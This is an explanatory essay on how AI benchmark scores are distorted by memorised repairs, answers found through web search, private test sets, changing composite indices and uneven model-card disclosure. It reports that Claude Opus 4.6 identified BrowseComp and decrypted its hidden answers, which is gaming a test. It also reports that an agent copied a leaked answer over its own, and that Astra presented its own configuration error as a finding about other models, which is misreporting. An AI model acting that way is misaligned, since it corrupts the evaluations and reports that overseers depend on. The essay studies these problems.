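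A model can write a correct repair and still fail such a task. It can also pass by remembering the official repair, so the two faults make each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option called edit_only that the report did not clearly specify. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django had added this option in about version 4.1, which it could only have known from its training.

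To see whether other companies' models had the same problem, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the official repair or exact details of the report for some tasks. Gemini gave the changed line of code and its line number when given only the task's identification number. Because GPT-5 could see the official repairs and might have revealed them, OpenAI used another model to check the worst cases for such leaks. OpenAI published examples but not how many tasks each model had memorized.

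The audit also makes very high scores suspicious. It found faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or 82 tasks. A model that solved every other task in the benchmark and none of these would score 83.6%. By 1 September 2026, according to Kadam, the best result was 97.00%, or 485 tasks, so that system must have solved at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. A very capable model may guess some of the missing details from a project's conventions, but memorization is a more plausible explanation for so many.

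The scores cannot be attributed mostly to memory. *BenchChecker* (2026) describes a tool for judging the credibility of results on such benchmarks, partly by working out which repairs a model has seen. One leading system solved 394 of the 500 tasks (78.8%) and 130 of the 174 tasks left after the tool's filter (74.7%). Models also failed some tasks whose repairs they had seen, most often because they did not find the faulty code.

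Together, these results suggest that contamination raised scores by between a few points and 15. That hardly affects the conclusion that models had become much better at repairing software since 2023, but it is more than the usual gap between rival models. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's announcement, so contamination could account for all the improvement in that period.

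Other organisations reacted at different speeds. Epoch AI, an independent research group, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and says it runs 484 of the tasks. Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 still included the benchmark, but the contents of the September card for Fable 5.1 list only related tests.

### Looking up the answers during a test

Models with web search can find a benchmark's questions and answers online while they are being tested. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) gave three Perplexity search products the questions from Humanity's Last Exam and recorded every page the products retrieved. For about 3% of the questions, the products found a copy of the benchmark with its answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. In one case, the model worked out its own answer, noticed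 that it differed from the one on the page, and gave the page's answer instead.

Questions with leaked answers might be easier than the rest, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and asked the same questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Only one question in thirty was affected, so the overall score would change by half a point at most. That is small, but the best models on this benchmark have sometimes been only a point or two apart.

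Blocking one website doesn't solve the problem, because copies of the answers exist elsewhere. When Han and colleagues instead limited the search to pages older than the benchmark, scores fell further for some products. The limit may have removed other copies of the answers, or it may have removed useful newer pages.

Leaks are much more common in older tests. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied medical benchmarks, whose questions are on many revision websites. Alibaba's research agent found the answers online to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a collection of medical entrance exam questions. It got 97.5% of those questions right, compared with 87.3% overall. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited a page with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another test.

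Developers now publish lists of the pages they block. The Fable 5.1 card has one for Humanity's Last Exam, and the Opus 5 card has one for that test and another for BrowseComp. Readers can see what a developer has excluded, but the lists cover only pages that somebody has already found. Companies with different lists also run slightly different tests.

A model can get past a list of blocked pages. While testing Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, Anthropic found cases in which the model identified the benchmark, located the encrypted answers and decrypted them. No web page showed these answers in readable form, so a search for leaked text would have missed them. Anthropic later corrected the score in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 from 83.97% to 83.73%. It also reran 11 problems from a multi-agent version with a longer list of blocked pages, and the model still solved 8. Finding the answers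 had therefore made less difference than one might expect, at least for a model that could already solve most of the test.

Another remedy is to let the model search only pages from before a certain date. Researchers use this to test forecasts of events that have already happened. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) shows that it works badly. When Google searches were limited by date, at least one result contained important later information for 71% of the questions, and for 41% at least one result revealed the answer. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. One cause is that websites update old articles without changing the date.

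The effect on the forecasts was large. The study used the Brier score, which for each question is

(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. With the leaked pages, a model averaged 0.10, which would be very good forecasting. Without them it averaged 0.24, hardly better than saying 50% every time. The study recommends saved copies of the web from the relevant date, which cannot change afterward. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend closed test environments, and want developers to publish what a model searched for and which pages it opened.

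### Private tests

Keeping the questions secret is the most thorough way to prevent both kinds of contamination, because a crawler can't collect them and a search engine can't find them, whatever the model's cutoff. OpenAI recommends more tests of this kind and cites its own GDPval as an example, since professionals write its tasks privately.

A secret test can correct for a developer's mistake. Anthropic first wrote that the only questions it had used to train Claude Opus 4.5 from ARC-AGI-1, an older puzzle test from the makers of ARC-AGI-3, were the public training questions. It later corrected the model's *System Card* (2025) to say that the training had also included the public test questions. In the same correction, Anthropic replaced a chart of scores on the public test with scores on ARC Prize's semi-private questions, which it had not used in training. The model can't have remembered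 the answers to those questions, though practice on the public ones may still have helped it with puzzles of this type.

Readers then have to trust whoever holds the questions. The holder may have financial ties to a company it tests. OpenAI, for example, paid for FrontierMath and could see most of its questions. The questions also don't stay entirely secret once they are used, because testing a commercial model requires sending them to the company's computers and relying on the company's promise not to keep them or train on them. ARC Prize calls such questions "semi-private" for this reason.

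Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Three engineers had reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified before its release, and a good part of the benchmark was still faulty. Liang, Chen and their colleagues could study it because anyone can download the tasks. If the tests had been private, a model that wrote correct repairs would have kept failing them, and only whoever held the tests could have found out why.

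In its own reports, OpenAI has switched to the public part of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination and no model that could reproduce a complete repair. This is a compromise, because those tasks are now on the web too and later models may well learn them. OpenAI suggests that benchmark makers put their files behind a password and add a canary string, a unique piece of text that developers can search for to remove the file from their training data. The string only works if developers search for it and if people who copy the questions copy the string as well.

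## Re-testing by outsiders and comparison of releases

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 could solve more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems. The next-best model had solved 2%. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and two days later Epoch reported that the released model solved about 10%.

*OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) said that the model had "performed worse than OpenAI originally stated", although Epoch had run a somewhat different test from OpenAI's, probably on a different version of the model.

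### Why o3 had two scores

| | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Unreleased version | Released version |
| Computing power | "Aggressive" settings | Probably less |
| Harness | OpenAI's own | Epoch's |
| Questions | Probably 180 | 290 |

OpenAI had mentioned one of these conditions at the start. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while working on an answer. OpenAI's December results also included a lower bound for o3, which matched Epoch's April result, as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* notes.

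Epoch suggested that differences in the harness, computing power or questions could explain the gap. Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* that OpenAI attributed it to tuning the released model for speed. ARC Prize, which had tested the earlier version of o3, agreed that the released one was a different model.

The change in questions can explain only part of the gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means that o3 solved at least 45. If the released version had solved the same 45 and none of the newer problems, it would still have scored 45/290, or 15.5%. Epoch had moved ten problems out of the private set to publish them, according to its data note on Our World in Data. Even if all ten were among the 45, the score would have been 12%. If Epoch kept the other old problems, this suggests that most of the drop came from the model, its computing power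 or the harness. Chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap, which is about four times its standard error.

A replication fails when the same test, repeated under the same conditions, gives a clearly different result. Such a failure is evidence that the first result was wrong. Epoch had the original questions but not the December version of o3 or OpenAI's harness and settings, so it couldn't attempt a replication. Its 10% therefore doesn't refute OpenAI's 25%, and both figures could be correct.

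Epoch's figure was more useful to a customer in April 2025 because it described the model on sale. OpenAI's figure had described a model that nobody outside the company could buy and few could test. A reader who took it as a forecast of the product's performance would have been badly wrong, even if OpenAI had measured it honestly.

### OpenAI's part in FrontierMath

OpenAI had also paid for the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 problems, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch was still finalising this set when it published the explanation, after OpenAI had announced o3's score.

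Epoch's contract with OpenAI barred it from revealing the company's involvement in FrontierMath without permission. Epoch asked for permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. It then named OpenAI as a partner without mentioning who owned the problems or who could see the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know these details either. The contract had allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch accepted that it should have done so more systematically.

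None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, but a developer can also gain an advantage without doing so, for example by looking at which problems its model gets wrong and adjusting the harness. Other companies couldn't do the same, because Epoch may not share the problems with anyone without OpenAI's written permission.

The 50 withheld solutions allow a partial check. If a model does much worse on those problems than on the other 250, its developer has probably made some use of the solutions to the 250. But a sample of 50 is so small that, for a model that solves about a quarter of the problems, Epoch could reliably detect only a difference of about 13 percentage points or more.

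OpenAI later commissioned harder problems, but its access to the solutions probably matters less for recent scores, since a model can evidently do very well without it. Claude Fable 5.1 got 87.8% on the hardest tier, and Anthropic presumably had no access to the solutions.

### Who tests new models now

Epoch still tests models from competing developers. It also reviews other organisations' benchmarks. In October 2026 it graded one as Verified and three as Flawed, and lacked the information to decide on another four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

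Artificial Analysis publishes results for many more models, often on the day of release. The company wrote on 1 September that it had "supported" Anthropic with an evaluation of Fable 5.1 before its launch, as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026). It has other ties to the industry. In November it launched a benchmark with Google DeepMind, whose models it ranks. Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, has invested in it, as his company disclosed in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

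Early access is valuable to a testing company even without payment, because most people look for results on launch day. It also gives the developer some influence, since the developer can choose not to invite a tester again. There is no sign that Artificial Analysis has softened its results for this reason. On Astra's release day, it reported that Astra's general score was no higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, though Astra cost two and a half times as much per token. A developer may also still be changing the model just before launch, so the tester may not have had the final version.

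Some reviewers also get early access. The newsletter Latent Space used more than 20 billion tokens of Astra before publishing its largely enthusiastic review on launch day. At OpenAI's list prices, that many tokens would have cost at least $20,000, even if nearly all had been repeated input billed at the cheapest rate. Few independent researchers could afford to check a model so thoroughly.

Government institutes also test some models before release. In August 2024, for example, the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. These institutes mostly look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, so their work is a limited check on the ordinary benchmark scores in an announcement.

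Most outsiders test models through the same API as paying customers, so they can't see the weights, the training data, or any filters the company has added. Sometimes they may not know which model answered. Artificial Analysis lists its main result for Claude Fable 5.2 under "Max, Default Fallback", which presumably means that another model can take over when the safeguards block a request. The score would then be for the service rather than for Fable 5.2 alone. Customers get that service, but a researcher studying one model would want a separate score for that model.

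### How a composite index works

Even reliable test results are hard to compare when there are dozens of them. A composite index combines several into one number. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis is a weighted average of nine tests:

index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₉s₉

Here s is the model's score on a test, from 0 to 100, and w is the weight of that test. The weights add up to 1. In version 5.0.1, they are:

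| Category | Test | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase: business projects lasting several weeks | 91 | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA: processes across several office programs | 657 | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf: questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0: changes to real software projects | 132 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0: tasks on a computer's command line | 66 | 10% |
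| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science: research tasks on the command line | 70 | 15% |
| | CritPt v2: hard physics problems | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience: factual questions | 3,000 | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond: a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam | 1,000 | 10% |

Each of the four categories makes up a quarter of the total. Raschka, who writes about language models, gives Mistral Large 4 as an example. The model scores 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general knowledge, for an average of 26.0.

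Weighting the categories equally is a choice, and different weights would change the total considerably. Mistral Large 4 would score 21.7 if science made up half the index and the other categories shared the rest, and 30.9 if knowledge work made up half. A law firm with no interest in physics would judge the model better by its knowledge work score than by the total.

The weights inside a category matter too. AA-Omniscience contributes two scores to the index, weighted 10% for correct answers and 5% for not guessing when the model lacks the answer. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guesses wrongly in 59% of such cases, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). This lowers its index score by only about three points compared with a model that never does so. Someone who needs reliable facts would probably want a much heavier penalty.

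AA-Briefcase needs an extra step because its results are Elo ratings, which have no natural maximum. Artificial Analysis converts them with

score = (Elo − 500) / 2000

and limits the result to between 0 and 1. It sets GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1000, which becomes 25%. Another 100 rating points would add five percentage points to the test score and 0.75 points to the index. The company fixes each model's rating for this purpose when it adds the model, so that later arrivals don't change the older totals.

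Artificial Analysis applies the same rules to every model. It gives instructions without solved examples, repeats some tests up to five times, and retries failed requests up to 30 times. Reasoning models may write as much as their developers allow, so the settings are not identical in practice. These shared rules remove much of the uncertainty about test conditions that makes developers' own tables hard to compare, but they can still suit some models better than others, as happened with the standard harness for ARC-AGI-3.

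Other AI models assess the quality of work in AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode and GDP.pdf, which together make up 35% of the index. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis divides the grading among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce bias towards a judge's own model family. This doesn't help if all the judges share a weakness, such as overrating long and confident reports.

### Current scores and what a point means

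These were the leading scores on 17 November 2026, the day before Google released Gemini 4 Neon:

| Model | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 |

Small differences in this table mean little. An index has a sampling error just as a single test does. If the errors of the separate tests (e) are independent, the error of the index is

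√(w₁²e₁² + w₂²e₂² + …)

Terminal-Bench-Science has only 70 tasks, so the score of a model that solves half of them has a standard error of about 6 points, which adds 0.9 points of error to the index. The combined error from the eight tests other than AA-Briefcase can reach about 1.5 points. Comparisons between two models are more precise than this because both do the same tasks. Fable 5.2's three-point lead is therefore fairly good evidence that it is better at this mixture of tasks, but Gemini 4 Carbon's one-point lead over Opus 5.5 is not. Opus 5.5 scored 58 three weeks earlier, and its one-point gain since then may come from a change in how Artificial Analysis calculates the AA-Briefcase ratings.

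Readers also have to check which version of the index a score comes from. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives Astra a score of 61 in September. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5, which replaced or revised several tests, and Astra's score fell to 57 even though the model had not become worse. Comparing September's 61 with the 62 of GPT-6.2 Astra would therefore show an improvement of one point instead of the real five. The error is larger for Anthropic's models. Fable 5.1 scored 66 on the old version and Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the new one, which looks like a slight decline, but no model scored above 58 when version 5 came out.

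Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index partly because models master them and partly to keep the answers out of training data. Tests with private questions or withheld answers make up 60% of version 5, more than in any earlier version. The company now also publishes a separate Progress Index, meant to track models over time on one continuous scale.

The index can also rise while a model gets worse at something. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on the Intelligence Index but three points lower on the company's separate index for coding agents. The coding score fell mainly because the new model did 14 points worse on a test of answering questions about code, where it more often left out key facts.

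Price is also separate from the score. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists an average cost of $26.54 and a time of 44 minutes for each task in the index. GPT-6.2 Sol matches the older GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of Astra's cost per task, and that saving may matter more to a customer than which model scores highest.

### Linking models that took different tests

A weighted average works only if every model has been run on every benchmark. Epoch AI wants to compare current models with those from years ago, which were tested on benchmarks that have since become too easy, so its *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale.

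The basic idea comes from school exams, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. They give each pupil an ability and each paper a difficulty, and look for the values that best fit all the results. In a simple version for AI models, the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

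Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a middle model scores 73%. If a is 1, the middle model is one unit more capable than the old one. On a harder benchmark, the middle model scores 50% and a new one scores 73%, so the new model is one unit more capable than the middle one. The new model is therefore two units above the old one, although no benchmark was run on both. The formula also predicts that the new model would score 88% on the easy benchmark.

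This depends on having enough models tested on both benchmarks to link them. If there are only a few, an unusual result from one shifts all the scores on the other side of the link. Epoch therefore has to estimate how uncertain each capability score is. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change of method intended to improve these estimates.

The formula also simplifies by giving each model a single capability value. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1 on the general index. When Epoch used only mathematics benchmarks, Astra scored 170, a record. On software engineering, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. A software company that used the general index to choose between the two would pick the one that scored lower on software engineering.

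Older models' scores can change when Epoch adds results or revises its method. By 23 October, Fable 5.1's score had risen from 164 to 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and just behind the two leaders, Astra and Opus 5.5. Both scores in a comparison should therefore come from the same day.

Four days later, Artificial Analysis published a less flattering result for Google. Gemini 4 Argon came sixth on its index with 50 points, behind five models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the best of which scored 58. Mantell and Stewart had just described Google as closer to the leading models than at any time since February. The two statements are compatible, because theirs concerns a change over time, but they give quite different impressions of Argon. The indices also contain different tests, and Argon evidently does better on Epoch's.

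A third index, from *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), ranks yet another model first, GPT-6.2 Astra, although the researchers found it bad at software engineering. The benchmark has 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. The researchers chose fields where they expect the most advanced models to be worth their price, and left out others, such as government and real estate. That choice is reasonable for investors who want to follow the most capable models, but it makes the index little help to a city council choosing a model.

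### Models with the same index score at work

To compare its index with its own staff's work, Epoch gave models tasks that its employees do regularly, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. It graded the results by hand against the standard it sets for employees. In the first round, published in October, six models did 11 tasks, and Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place with an average of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

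The 65% is the share of an employee's requirements that the work met, not the share of tasks done well enough to use. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. The requirements it missed may also be the hardest. In one experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An employee who made this mistake could do most of the other steps correctly and still produce a misleading report.

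On 17 November, Epoch published results for newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 were roughly equal at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but on tasks from Epoch's own work, Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than Astra's average of 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither model met the employee standard on any task.

The gap most likely exists because benchmarks consist mostly of clearly defined tasks with checkable answers. Hong and colleagues had already found in October that models did better at such tasks than at ones requiring judgement, such as inferring a house style from examples. Two models can be equally good at solving stated problems even when one is much better at working out what somebody wants.

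In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, thinks that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to understand what the user meant. He adds that it seems very good at producing what "an AI grader will regard highly". This could help explain a gap between results on AI-graded tests and hand-graded work, but not a gap involving benchmarks where a program checks the answer. Epoch also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason to be careful with any AI judge.

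Epoch's study averages results over only 11 tasks, so the measured gap between two models is imprecise. If the difference between them typically varies by 25 points from task to task, the average difference has a standard error of about 7.5 points. The true gap could then easily be 10 points or 25, but it is unlikely to be zero. All the work comes from one research organisation, and a hospital or a shipping company might rank the models differently. Epoch also drops tasks that models have learned to do, so the average can understate progress between rounds. It dropped simple charts, for example, after Fable 5.1 began to produce acceptable ones.

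Hand grading takes far more time than running a benchmark, so few organisations will do it for every release. But a company about to spend a lot on a model could run ten of its own past tasks through two candidate models. The people who normally check such work could then grade the results without knowing which model produced them. Their grades would probably help the company choose more than a difference of two or three points on an index would.

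### Comparing the documents

Indices compare only what somebody has scored, so a reader who wants to compare how developers tested their models for safety, or what limits they found, has to read the release documents. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) tried to do this in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, written for the newsletter Free Systems. They collected 22 model and system cards, along with supporting pages, totaling about 476,000 words. At 250 words a minute, that would take almost 32 hours to read. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or two hours of reading each, and Anthropic's were the longest.

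Campsie and colleagues found that the documents were hard to compare, even for someone with the time to read them. Some consist mainly of benchmark results, while others give more space to safety tests or to the decision to release the model. Developers often invent their own tests, sometimes because no existing test covers the risk they are worried about. As a result, two releases can each report many scores but have very few tests in common. Even when both include the same test, the conditions may differ.

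The common tests are also becoming less useful, because the leading models score close to the maximum on several of them. A harder test separates the models again, but older models often have no score on it, so readers can't compare them with newer releases. A linked scale like Epoch's makes some of these comparisons possible again, but it requires more assumptions.

A longer card has room for unfavourable results and for details of how the developer ran each test, although length alone is not a reliable measure of openness. Specialists can use these details and explain what matters to people who don't read them. Grok 4.6, from August 2026, was the first xAI model with an extensive card, and outsiders can now examine far more of xAI's testing than before.

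A card's length is a poor guide to whether it answers a particular question. Astra's is the longest of OpenAI's cards in the collection, at about 28,000 words, yet it omits the model's knowledge cutoff and the number of questions in the test of false statements that Reuel and Hardy criticised, which together would have taken up two lines. Much of the length may be routine. Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards regularly, writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that he tries to skip the many parts that have to be there "in case something goes wrong" but contain nothing unexpected. A reader without that experience can't easily tell which parts to skip.

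A long report can make an important result harder to find. If a developer reports 100 tests and one went badly, it has technically disclosed that result, but most readers will see only the summary. Such results would be easier to spot if developers agreed to use short tables with the same headings for every model.

Campsie and colleagues summarized each model on a card similar to a Pokémon card. Free Systems' *Model Cards* had grown to 28 models by the end of November, though none was newer than September. The format makes it easy to see what kinds of tests a developer reported but leaves little room for test conditions. Astra's card, for example, lists a score of 99.9 on ARC-AGI-3 and briefly describes what the test measures, but does not mention the harness.

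## How disclosure became expected and then partly required

*Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a January 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed a short card with the same headings for every model. For years developers published such documents voluntarily. The European Union and California now require some disclosure, mainly about training data and catastrophic risks, but neither requires developers to tell the public how they ran a benchmark.

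### The proposal of 2019

Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to publish one or two pages with each model. They suggested nine headings, including the model's version and date, its intended use, the data behind it, test results, and any caveats.

The main concern in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" was that an average score can hide bad results for some groups of people. The paper therefore called for separate results by characteristics such as age, sex and skin type, and for combinations of these. One example was a program that judged whether the person in a photograph was smiling. When it labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups, a difference that its overall accuracy could not show.

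Mitchell and colleagues also asked developers to name the test data, explain why they chose it and how they prepared it, and state how uncertain the results were. Many benchmark tables in current announcements would not meet these requirements. The proposal was more lenient about training data, because Mitchell and colleagues accepted that companies might be unable to share the details. It had no heading for a knowledge cutoff, since a model such as a smile detector has no knowledge of events that could go out of date.

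Model cards spread unevenly. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a study of 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face, which found that only 44.2% of the models had a card and that the cards had no common structure.

### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

In 2020, OpenAI published a breakdown of GPT-3's training mix. About 60% came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, 22% from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, 16% from two collections of books and 3% from Wikipedia. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) notes that OpenAI published no such breakdown for GPT-4.

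In the GPT-4 report of March 2023, OpenAI declined to give the model's size, architecture, hardware, computing power or training method, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, but that he expected safety to matter more as models became stronger. OpenAI said it would share further details with outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

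OpenAI was much more open about testing. The report gave the cutoff date with its footnote and explained how OpenAI ran the exams and checked for contamination. A long system card described the safety tests. Most large developers now publish detailed accounts of how they tested a model but disclose very little about what they made it from.

### Promises to publish

On 21 July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to publish a report with every significant new model, covering its capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, and safety tests. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024.

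A knowledge cutoff is arguably a limitation, so a company that fully kept this promise would have stated the cutoff. But the commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than the best models then available, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. They also set no deadline, format or penalty.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, this time including xAI, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks and to be open about how they applied them. Each company could withhold information if it judged that publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.

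### Two disputes in spring 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Tulsee Doshi, who headed product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model's safety, and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. In mid-April, Google published a six-page card, which Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called "meager".

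OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that there would not be one, because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". In May, when OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was no more intelligent than o3. Around that time, OpenAI also published a web page of safety test results that included results for GPT-4.1.

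OpenAI had the better defence because its 2023 promise covered only models more powerful than those already available, and it already had stronger models than the new one. Google's defence that its model was experimental was weak. Anyone could try the model free in the Gemini app within days of its release, and the experimental label did not change what it might do for them.

In both cases, whether the company had to publish a report depended on a label it chose itself. OpenAI's label also had little to do with what customers needed. GPT-4.1 was made for programmers, who needed to know its limits whether or not it was the company's best model.

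xAI was later than either company. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card, which drew public criticism from researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, and published a short one in August. Campsie and colleagues count Grok 4.6, from August 2026, as the first Grok model with an extensive card. By that time California required a report from developers of the largest models, and the EU had just begun to enforce its own rules, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from custom and how much from law.

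### The European summary of training data

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, nine days after the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) introduced the official form that companies must use.

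The form covers every stage of training. The developer has to give the month and year in which it last obtained training data, and say whether it continues to train the model on new data after that date. It also has to describe six kinds of source:

| Source | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, meaning more than 3% of all the public data of that type, and a general description of the rest |
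| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it used any, and whether this was text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names only if already public, otherwise a general description |
| Websites it crawled | The crawler's name and behaviour, the period of collection, the types of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Users' data | Whether it used conversations with the model or data from its other products, and which products |
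| Synthetic data | Which AI models produced it |

The list of domain names is the most demanding item. A developer that crawled 20 million domains would have to name 2 million of them, so the Commission lets developers provide the list as a downloadable file. Small companies need to list only 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

The Commission required less detail where it saw a trade secret. Developers don't have to reveal how much each source contributed, and they report the total amount of training data only as one of three very broad ranges. Open Future complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission adopted the categories Open Future had proposed but replaced its precise quantities with these ranges. In Maynard's comparison of 11 summaries, *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is in the same range for text as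 SmolLM3, a small open model with 3 billion weights.

A developer must publish the summary by the day the model goes on the EU market, in a clearly visible place on its website and wherever else it distributes the model. The "experimental" label that Google relied on in 2025 would not by itself postpone this deadline, because a model with that label can still be on the market.

Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. If a company can't recover some of the information about an old model without disproportionate effort, it has to say so and explain why.

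For the first year, nobody could punish a company for ignoring the rule. The Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can also examine models itself and restrict access to them.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, had found the office very cooperative until then. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI companies, a separate matter, as the first test of the new powers.

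### Documents for regulators and business customers

The AI Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation that the public never sees. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 includes a form for this documentation. According to The Decoder, the form covers a model's architecture, training methods, data sources and energy use.

The *Model Documentation Form* marks each item with its intended readers. Companies that want to build the model into their own products should receive the items marked for them without having to ask. The AI Office and national authorities receive the items marked for them only after the AI Office makes a formal request stating its legal basis and purpose. A company that buys access to Astra may therefore be entitled to information that an ordinary ChatGPT user can't get.

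Annex XI of the EU AI Act is also the part of European law that comes closest to covering benchmark conditions. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, it requires a detailed description of how the developer evaluated the model, including the criteria, measures and results. A good description would have to mention the harness. But the developer prepares it for the AI Office, so it doesn't help a reader who wants to compare two announcements.

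A company that refuses to sign the code must still publish a summary. xAI published one for Grok 4.5, and Maynard notes that it was the first company in the comparison to do so without having signed.

### California's two laws

California passed AB 2013, its law on training data, in September 2024. Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to post a "high-level summary" of their training data before they offer Californians a new or substantially changed generative AI system. The law also covers systems released since the start of 2022 and does not exempt small companies.

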